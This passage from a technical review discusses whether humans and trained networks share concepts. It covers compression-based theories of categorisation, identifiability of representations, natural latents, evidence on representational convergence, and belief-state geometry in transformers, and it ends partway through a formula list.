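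Emmanuel Pothos and Nick Chater proposed in 2002 that people prefer the grouping that gives the shortest description of how similar objects are to each other. Four objects form six pairs, and comparing the similarity of every pair with that of every other takes 15 yes-or-no answers, or 15 bits. Dividing the objects into two groups of two implies that the two pairs within groups are each more similar than any of the four pairs across groups, which gives eight of the 15 answers. There are seven ways to divide four objects into two groups, so specifying the division takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and the description becomes about 5.2 bits shorter. If some of the eight answers are wrong, correcting them takes extra bits.

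Simplicity in this sense is closely related to prediction. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for something with probability p, which is also the log loss of a forecaster who gives it that probability. The shortest total description therefore corresponds to the most probable hypothesis, if simpler hypotheses have suitably higher prior probabilities. But Pothos and Chater's learner compresses similarities between items, and a grouping that compresses them well may not be the best one for predicting whether a mushroom is poisonous.

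A third approach uses rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses some detail. Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, suggest that people's concepts minimise

I(X; C) + β × (average distortion)

Here I(X; C) is the mutual information between an object X and the concept C that stands for it, or how many bits about the object the concept keeps. Distortion measures how inaccurately the concept represents the object. Imel and Zaslavsky calculate it by combining the log loss in predicting the object's label with the squared distance between the object and the concept's average member. The parameter β sets the weight given to accuracy. At β = 0, one concept covers everything, and as β increases, the number of concepts grows until each object has its own. The scale set by β thus runs from prototypes to memories of individual examples.

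With its parameters fitted to the data, the theory explained 93% of the variation in how people classified drawings of rocket ships, and 82% for ellipses of varying shape and brightness. Two older models explained over 99% for the ellipses, but with more adjustable parameters. The theory also failed to predict a well-known result about a category defined by two attributes together, such as one that contains black triangles and white squares but not white triangles or black squares. People learn this category more easily than three others that the theory ranks as no harder. A short rule can describe it, which is some evidence that people use rules to form categories.

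Each value of β has a different optimum, and Imel and Zaslavsky chose the value that best matched their participants. A good fit therefore means that people compress efficiently at some level, but it doesn't explain why they compress to that level.

### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used a similar trade-off to compare human categories with groupings from more than 40 language models, and concluded that the models are more efficient. Their human data came from three classic studies of 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and included ratings of how typical each item is. They used the k-means algorithm to divide each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, into as many groups as there were human categories.

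The groups matched the human categories fairly well, with the models averaging about 0.55 at their best layers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. But the embeddings reflected typicality poorly. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and for most models, such ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with how close the item's embedding was to the category's embedding.

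Shani and colleagues measured efficiency by adding the number of bits a grouping keeps about each item to the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Lower scores are better. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models are biased towards statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories that allow more flexible reasoning.

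The comparison favored k-means, though. For a given number of groups, k-means looks for the grouping with the smallest squared distances, which are one of the two things the score measures. These distances are also measured in the model's own embedding space. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding placed a shark at 0, a whale at 1, a cow at 5 and a bat at 6. The k-means groups would be {shark, whale} and {cow, bat}, with a score of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The human grouping, {whale, cow, bat} and {shark}, would have a much worse score of 0.81 + 3.5 = 4.31, although it predicts perfectly which of the animals suckle their young.

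The usual form of this trade-off, called the information bottleneck, measures prediction by how much information a compressed summary gives about another variable that matters. Shani and colleagues say that they had no such variable, so they used the closeness of items within groups instead. Their score therefore doesn't show which categories predict better. Across 13 models, the score also had no significant correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). The study doesn't test the idea that human categories are inefficient because they support flexible reasoning, since it has no measure of flexibility.

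Human categories look much better when the measure includes communication. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) found that colour vocabularies across languages come close to the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) extended this to household containers. In their model, a speaker names a container and a listener works out which kind of thing the speaker has in mind. The vocabulary's accuracy depends on the listener's extra log loss, so it is a measure of prediction.

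Their data covered the names that Dutch and French speakers gave to 192 containers. On a scale where 0 is the theoretical optimum, Dutch scored 0.16 and French 0.18. They shuffled which containers received which pattern of names, 10,000 times for each language. The shuffled vocabularies averaged 0.29 and 0.31, and none did as well as the real one. However, the measure of which containers are alike came from Dutch speakers, who had sorted them into piles. This gave the human categories some advantage, just as the models' groups had an advantage in the work of Shani and colleagues.

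A vocabulary can compress more without compressing better. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025), language models learned random colour vocabularies over many rounds, each round learning from the output of the last. The vocabularies became more efficient, as they do with people. But most models ended up with simple vocabularies, and only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of efficient vocabularies found in human languages. A vocabulary with more colour words keeps more information, and it can be just as efficient for people who need finer distinctions.

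A compression score can also leave out uses of categories other than communication. Grouping patients by symptom similarity might be the best way to predict one symptom from another, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to group them by cause. One could count this as prediction too, by adding the effects of each treatment to the list of things to predict. But with enough freedom to choose the list, researchers can make almost any category look like the best one. The claim that people have the categories that predict best is therefore testable only if researchers decide what the categories should predict, and how much each prediction matters, before they look at the categories people use.

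## Must two systems that predict equally well use the same concepts?

If a person and an AI system both predict well, one might hope that they have to use the same concepts. In general they don't. Suppose two psychologists, Alice and Bob, want to predict how students score on a set of tests. Alice explains the scores with two latent variables, verbal ability v and mathematical ability m. In her model the two are independent, and each has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Bob explains the same scores with overall ability a and a leaning towards maths b, where

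- a = (v + m)/√2
- b = (m − v)/√2

Bob's variables are Alice's variables rotated by 45 degrees. The joint probability density of v and m depends only on v² + m², which equals a² + b², so a and b are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The two models therefore assign the same probability to every set of scores. Their log loss is identical, and no amount of test data could show that one of them has the right concepts.

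People can understand both descriptions in this case. But a rotation by 20 degrees predicts equally well and gives variables such as 0.94v + 0.34m, which would be hard to name.

### What data alone cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises far beyond normal distributions. In a disentangled representation, each number tracks a single underlying factor, such as the size or position of an object in an image. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any model with two or more independent continuous latent variables, there are infinitely many other sets of variables that have the same distribution but are completely entangled with the originals, so that changing one original variable changes all the new ones. The data alone therefore cannot determine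 which set generated it.

This also works for variables that are not normally distributed, such as two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can stretch each one separately until it has a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and then undo the stretching. The point (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.5). The new variables are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but each depends on both of the old ones.

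Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods that were supposed to produce disentangled representations. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. They also did not find that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed to learn a later task, which had been a main reason for wanting it.

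Further assumptions or information can make the variables unique again. Linear independent component analysis, for example, assumes that the observations are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian variables. If two independent variables are spread evenly over the same range, their joint values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, where an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. The model also rules out the stretching trick, because it allows only weighted sums. Under these assumptions, the data determine the variables except for their order and scale. Labels for some of the factors can also help, as can known relations between observations, such as two images being successive frames of a video.

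### When equal predictions fix a representation

Networks that predict a label or the next word have less freedom than Alice and Bob, because the last step of their calculation has a fixed form. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, and it also has a vector g(y) for each possible output y. It then computes the probability of each output with a formula called the softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all outputs y′

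GPT-2, an early language model, does this for about 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem about such models that several groups had already proved. If two models with the same M give the same probabilities for every input, and a condition called diversity holds, then one model's representation f(x) is an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

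The proof is short. Pick a reference output y₀ and take logarithms, so that the sum in the softmax cancels:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must also be equal:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Each output y gives one linear equation for f(x), so M suitable outputs determine its M numbers. The solution is f(x) = A f′(x), where A is the same matrix for every input.

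The diversity condition ensures that suitable outputs exist. It requires M outputs whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and M inputs with the same property. There must therefore be more outputs than dimensions. Language models usually meet this requirement easily, but an image classifier with ten labels and a 512-dimensional last layer cannot.

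When the theorem applies, a linear probe can recover the same concepts from either model's last layer, just as it could from a layer of AlexNet before and after Bau and colleagues rotated it.

As in that experiment, the individual units need not stand for the same things. Suppose one model has a unit for "plural" and another for "animal". A second model could have one unit for their sum and another for their difference, make the same predictions, and have no unit for either concept. Unlike a rotation, a linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, which changes the distances between inputs and sometimes which ones are neighbours. The theorem covers only the last layer, so two networks that predict identically could still differ in earlier layers.

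### When nearly equal predictions do not

Two networks trained separately will almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues therefore asked whether networks with nearly the same probabilities have nearly equivalent representations. They proved that this need not be so when KL divergence measures the closeness of the predictions, and their proof constructs a counterexample:

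1. Take a model whose output vectors g(y) all have the same length ρ, and in which each input's f(x) points most nearly towards the vector of its predicted label.
2. Make a second model by permuting the output vectors among the labels.
3. In the second model, move each f(x) so that it has the same length as before and the same angle to its label's new vector.
4. Increase ρ in both models.

A small case with four labels and two dimensions shows what happens. The vectors point in these directions:

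| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | cat | dog | lorry | car |
| Model 2 | cat | lorry | dog | car |

Let f(x) have length 1 and point exactly at the right label. With ρ = 3, both models give "cat" a probability of 0.907 for a photograph of a cat. They differ on the unlikely labels. Model 1 gives "dog" 0.045 and "lorry" 0.002, and Model 2 swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is 0.19 bits. With ρ = 10, both give "cat" more than 0.9999, and the divergence falls to 0.0007 bits.

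The representations stay the same as ρ grows, and they are not linear maps of each other. In Model 1, a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles, so a linear probe can recover "animal". In Model 2, the animals are at opposite ends of one axis and the vehicles are at opposite ends of the other. No straight line separates the animals from the vehicles, so a linear probe must get at least one of the four labels wrong.

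Nielsen and colleagues simulated a larger construction of this kind. As the length of the output vectors rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001; it is 1 when the representations are linear maps of each other.

When every input has a single correct label, two models can come as close as one likes to zero loss and still have unrelated representations. This is because log loss weights each output by how often it occurs, while the representation depends on the logarithm of every probability, including the tiny ones. If a model lowers the probability of "lorry" for a cat photograph from one in a million to one in a billion, its expected loss hardly changes, but the score f(x)·g(lorry) has to fall a lot relative to the other scores.

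A construction shows that such pairs exist, but training might never produce them. To test whether it does, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks were always next to automobiles, but some other neighbours changed between runs. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. These two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

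The example is a weaker test of the theorem than it seems, because the two models were about equally good overall but gave different probabilities for particular images. The KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, almost as large as their losses. The models also had to fit ten classes into only two dimensions, so ordinary networks may vary less.

In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with layers from 16 to 256 units wide. They used 20 random seeds for each width and kept the networks with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks had more similar representations. Their predictions were also more similar, as measured by a distance that Nielsen and colleagues designed to take account of unlikely outputs. They proved that two models must have similar representations if the distance between their predictions is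 small enough. The distance between the CIFAR-10 models was too large for this result to apply.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measures closeness by the difference between two models' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax. A small difference in logits guarantees that the representations are nearly linear maps of each other. A small KL divergence also gives a guarantee if every output always has a probability of at least some τ, but the bound on the squared logit distance is 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million and the guarantee has no practical value.

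They also tested the difference on distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's outputs. The teacher had learned to identify a bird's class and an attribute such as the colour of its crest. A linear probe could recover the attribute from the teacher's representation with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise KL divergence identified the class with 93% accuracy, slightly better than the teacher, but the probe recovered the attribute with only 6% accuracy, where chance was 3%. Students trained to match the logits identified the class with 92% accuracy, and the probe recovered the attribute with 72–75% accuracy.

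So a network can predict labels very well and still lose a concept that people understand. But it isn't clear how much the objective itself is responsible. The students that matched logits also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, so the others had not found the best solution to their own task.

### Natural latents

The results so far compare whole representations. Two predictors might still have to share particular concepts, even if everything else about them differs. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when they must. They also imagine an Alice and a Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Each latent variable has to explain everything the two observations have in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob has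 chosen.

The answer depends on two properties that a latent variable Λ can have:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once we know the bias, we can learn nothing about the next roll from the previous one. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because we can see the colour in any one patch. A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent.

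Their main theorem is that any variable with the mediation property determines every variable with the redundancy property. Suppose Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice can calculate hers from either observation, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂). Once Bob's variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two values are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

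It follows that if Alice has a natural latent, any latent variable that Bob could use must contain it. If Bob also has a natural latent, each latent determines the other.

The other theorem shows that Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is redundant, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable would then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ determined it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too.

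Both theorems also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in mediation, ε_med, by a KL divergence, and the error in redundancy, ε_red, by the entropy left in Λ given only one observation. The remaining uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediating one, is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

They illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med = 0. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same one. The medians can easily differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half (a probability of about 6%). An exact calculation gives ε_red = 0.058 bits, so by the theorem, the bias must determine the median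 to within about 0.12 bits.

Categories can satisfy the conditions too. In the earlier collection, half the animals are birds, and 90% of the birds but only 10% of the others fly. Knowing whether an animal flies leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is a bird, so the category is far from redundant across single attributes. But suppose there are ten attributes like flight, all independent given the category, split into two groups of five. Either group alone leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty. Any latent variable that fully explains the correlation between the two groups must then leave at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty about whether the animal is a bird. This supports the intuition that "bird" is a good concept because so many different attributes indicate it.

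Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some quantity calculated from X₁ alone always equals one calculated from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. The halves of a torn banknote might qualify if both carry the serial number and have nothing else in common. The heights of two sisters don't qualify because, although they are correlated, no informative quantity calculated from one height always equals a quantity calculated from the other.

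Even approximate natural latents can be harder to find than the examples suggest. Both batches of coin flips give a good estimate of the bias, but the estimates are not guaranteed to match to many decimal places. Rounding to the nearest tenth makes them agree most of the time, but the batches still share information about where the bias lies within that rounding interval. Finer rounding improves mediation because it leaves less of this shared information out, but it worsens redundancy because the rounded estimates agree less often.

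The theorems also leave the rotation problem unsolved. If each half of Alice's tests is enough to work out both of a student's abilities, then the pair (v, m) and Bob's pair (a, b) are both natural latents. The theorems guarantee that each pair determines the other, so a translation between the two predictors exists, but they don't guarantee that the translation is simple or that both predictors use the same variables.

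### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the much broader claim that very different minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same concepts. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that an abstraction usually summarises the information in some part of the world that is relevant far away, and that such summaries can often be much simpler than the thing they describe. For example, the angle of a gear is nearly all that the rest of a machine depends on, although the gear contains an enormous number of atoms. Under the hypothesis, people's concepts are mostly summaries of this kind.

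Natural latents provide some support for the idea that equally good predictors converge on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a predictor with limited capacity to pass on information will tend to represent a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that explains what the observations have in common. A system that must not depend too heavily on any one input should also tend to represent it, because it contains all the information that is repeated in every input. They offer both arguments as intuition, not as a theorem about trained networks.

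A common objection to the hypothesis is that abstractions depend on the observer (*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a post mentioned in *Abstractions are not Natural*). Which information is relevant far away depends on what an observer can sense, what it wants to predict and at what scale. People who have never seen snow are unlikely to have a concept of it. Defenders reply that these people would soon recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere cold. That seems plausible, but it supports the weaker hypothesis that the environment offers a limited set of useful concepts and different observers learn different ones.

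The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on which two observations to treat as separate. Different ways of dividing up the world can have different natural latents, and the theorems don't determine which divisions will matter to a system. They also don't show that the resulting concepts are the ones humans use. That requires evidence about people, and the sorting experiments suggest that people sometimes choose simpler categories than would be best for prediction.

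### Do trained networks converge?

Trained networks often resemble each other more than the theorems require. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that images and text are both projections of the same world, so a network that learns enough about either will come to represent that world. It also argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ.

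To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned images from Wikipedia. They found each image's nearest neighbours in the vision model's representation and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's. The score is the proportion of neighbours the two lists share. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models, even when neither model had been trained on images and text together. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and colleagues, who found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. This is a closer match than linear identifiability implies, since a linear map could have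 mixed those units together.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. Other researchers have questioned the evidence itself.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores can rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider layers give some measures a higher score by chance. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, so the reported score can also rise by chance. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the score each time. They then set the zero point near the top of the range of scores from shuffled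 pairs.

This correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare all the distances in a representation. The correlation between one such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and the language model's quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

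*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) finds that vision and language models agree only coarsely even about which items are neighbours. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions, it might be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model. When the collection grew from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, the share of neighbours that one vision model and one language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

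The score barely changed when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so vision and language models do agree about broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to a point. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, those that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer agreed more closely with the vision model.

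Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from testing whether the networks agree on finer distinctions. They also show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore regard convergence on overall distances as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly notes that shared neighbours and CKA differ in scale and in what they compare.

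Vision and language models probably agree on coarse categories. There is much less evidence that they agree on the details, or that they will as they improve.

Prediction may not explain all the similarity either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 after training. Networks with similar architectures can evidently get high scores before they have learned anything, so a high score is weak evidence of a shared model of the world. The lower score after training doesn't show that the models' concepts became less alike, because these scores are sensitive to the shape of the network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality even from genuine convergence, because networks might have picked up the same spurious correlations.

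Two networks may also agree with each other but not with people. Two image classifiers, for example, may place the same images close together because both rely on texture, where a person would go by shape. When networks do agree with people, this may be because people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Even networks that group items much as people do may not match the structure within each group. The language models that Shani and colleagues studied matched human categories fairly well but mostly failed to reflect which members people find typical.

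Measures based on distances or neighbours are also unaffected by rotation, because rotating a representation leaves every distance unchanged. Two networks could therefore get a perfect score even if neither has a single unit that people can interpret.

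## What does a network have to represent to predict a sequence optimally?

For small artificial processes, researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would represent and check whether trained networks match it. Nobody can do this calculation for photographs or ordinary text, and comparing large networks with each other doesn't supply the answer. The small processes are mostly hidden Markov models, which have a set of states that an observer can't see. At each step, the process emits a token that the observer sees and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

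### Why knowing the process is not enough

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give the example of the Zero-One-Random process, which repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. A typical stretch is 011010010. The process has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle.

Someone who knows this rule but ignores the position can do no better than give 0 and 1 equal probability every time, which costs 1 bit per token. Someone who also knows the position has an average loss of a third of a bit, since only every third digit is uncertain. A predictor therefore has to work out the position from the tokens. Its belief state is its probability distribution over the hidden states, and each new token x changes the old belief state η into a new one, η′, by Bayes' rule:

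η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The sum in the denominator is the probability the predictor assigned to x before seeing it.

Suppose the predictor starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1:

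- If the process was about to emit its fixed 0, it could not have emitted a 1.
- If it was about to emit its fixed 1, it did so with certainty. This contributes 1/3, and the random digit comes next.
- If it was about to emit the random digit, a 1 had probability 1/2. This contributes 1/6, and the fixed 0 comes next.

Dividing by the sum, 1/2, gives a belief of 2/3 that the random digit is next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 is next. The probability that a 0 follows is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

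Repeating the calculation for longer sequences gives seven belief states in all:

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random digit next | Probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A predictor can always find the position within three tokens, but until then it needs more belief states than the process has hidden states. Three of these belief states, before any tokens, after the sequence 10 and after the sequence 01, give the same prediction for the next token. A predictor that merged them would predict the next token equally well but the one after it less well. If the next token is a 1, the probability that a 0 follows it is 2/3 when no tokens came before, 1/2 after 10 and 1 after 01.

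In computational mechanics, the field that studies the limits of prediction, the general version of this rule is that an optimal predictor can treat two histories alike only if they imply the same probabilities for the entire future. Shai and colleagues explain that this applies directly to recurrent networks, which pass a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. A recurrent network can reach the lowest possible loss only if that summary contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

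### Infinitely many belief states

Seven belief states are few enough to list and describe, but another three-state process, Mess3, has infinitely many. Each of its three states has its own letter, A, B or C. In the version Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

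Because any state can emit any letter, the predictor never becomes certain of the state. One A raises the probability of A's state from 1/3 to 0.85, a second to 0.975, and a third to 0.988. The order of the letters also matters. The three states have probabilities 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 after A then B, and 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 after B then A. Longer histories keep producing new belief states.

We can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. Seeing an A moves every point in the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle towards the A corner, and B and C do the same towards their own corners. The next letter shrinks all three triangles again. Repeating this endlessly produces a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale.

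Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences from Mess3. It learned only to predict the next letter. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. In this network the list had 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to estimate the three beliefs from them, and plotting the estimates in the triangle reproduced the fractal.

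A regression with 64 input variables might find a pattern by accident, so the paper includes several controls. A regression fitted to 20% of the data had errors on the rest that were about as small as when it was fitted to all the data. When the belief states were shuffled among the network's inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and networks with a lower loss represented it more accurately.

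The results on Mess3 show that a simple process can be complicated to predict optimally. A person could learn the rules of Mess3 in a minute, but nobody could name all the belief states of an optimal predictor. One could name rough regions of the triangle, such as "probably in A's state", but a predictor that remembered only the region would lose some accuracy. Each belief state is still just three probabilities, so people can interpret the three coordinates even though the belief states don't form a list of categories.

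However, Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network represents beliefs. The probability that the next letter is A is always about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. As Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, a linear probe therefore cannot distinguish a network that represents beliefs about Mess3 from one that represents only probabilities for the next letter.

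### Information beyond the next token

An optimal predictor sometimes has to represent information that doesn't help it predict the next digit. The random-random-XOR process (RRXOR) emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, which are the probability distributions over the hidden states that a predictor can reach as it observes digits. Once the predictor knows its place in the cycle, the first digit doesn't help it predict the second, which is random, but it must remember the first to predict the third.

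Shai and colleagues could accurately recover the belief states from all the layers of a transformer trained on RRXOR together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the theoretical belief states closely matched the distances between their representations in the network (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between next-token probabilities matched them poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information useful only for predicting later tokens. The last layer can discard this information because it only has to predict the next token.

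A transformer may not need belief states like these. Unlike a recurrent network, it can look back at earlier tokens, so next-token training puts no pressure on it to compress the past into a summary at each step, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They add a second training task, in which the last layer's next output must be predictable from its current output and the next token. They prove that a network that does both tasks perfectly has a summary of everything in the past that is relevant to the future. The proof establishes what information the summary contains but not how it is encoded, so people could still be unable to read it.

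Optimal prediction also doesn't guarantee that a linear readout can extract the beliefs. Under some conditions, networks that make the same predictions must have last layers that differ only by a linear map, but the RRXOR belief states are not in the last layer. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly. The linear form in trained networks must therefore come partly from how they learn.

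### How attention builds the shapes

The belief update works through the tokens one at a time, but a transformer processes all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how single-layer transformers get around this when they predict Mess3. In these transformers, attention first adds to each position a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones. A small network called an MLP then transforms the result at each position separately.

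In the triangle of beliefs, attention adds an arrow for each letter, pointing towards that letter's corner. The arrow's weight shrinks by a constant factor for every step back in the sequence. In one version of Mess3 the factor was 0.55, so a letter two steps back counts about 30% as much as the latest one. The influence of the process's earlier state on its current state fades by the same factor at each step.

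Adding up a separate correction for each letter only approximates the right belief. In that version of Mess3, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits the state's own letter with probability 0.6. After three As, separate corrections would add up to a belief of 0.83 in A's state, while the exact belief is 0.79. Piotrowski and colleagues found the corresponding distortion in the networks. After attention, the representation was a fractal that differed from an ideal predictor's, and the MLP then stretched and compressed it into the right shape.

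The architecture also mattered when the process stayed in its state less than a third of the time. An A one step back is then evidence that the process is not in A's state now, while an A two steps back is evidence that it is. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a network with one set of weights, called an attention head, could not give the two A's opposite effects and predicted worse. A network with two heads succeeded by using arrows in opposite directions for odd and even distances. Someone who examined only the two heads might look for two concepts in the data, but the network needed the second head only because the weights cannot be negative.

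### Separate beliefs about separate parts

A belief state over m hidden states takes m − 1 numbers to specify, which becomes too many to represent directly as m grows. Shai and colleagues note that in a game such as Othello, the belief states correspond to board positions, which would explain why a network trained on moves represents the board. But such a game has far more possible positions than any network has dimensions, so the network must store its belief states in compressed form.

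One way to compress them is to keep separate beliefs about separate parts. Suppose two unrelated processes run side by side, each with three hidden states. There are nine combinations of states, so a belief about the combinations takes eight numbers. Separate beliefs take two numbers for each process, four in all. If the processes are independent given the tokens, nothing is lost, because multiplying the two beliefs gives the probability of any combination. CrossCat made the same kind of saving when it categorised animals by taxonomy and ecology separately. For N processes with d₁, …, d_N hidden states, the two options take

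- joint: (d₁ × … × d_N) − 1 numbers
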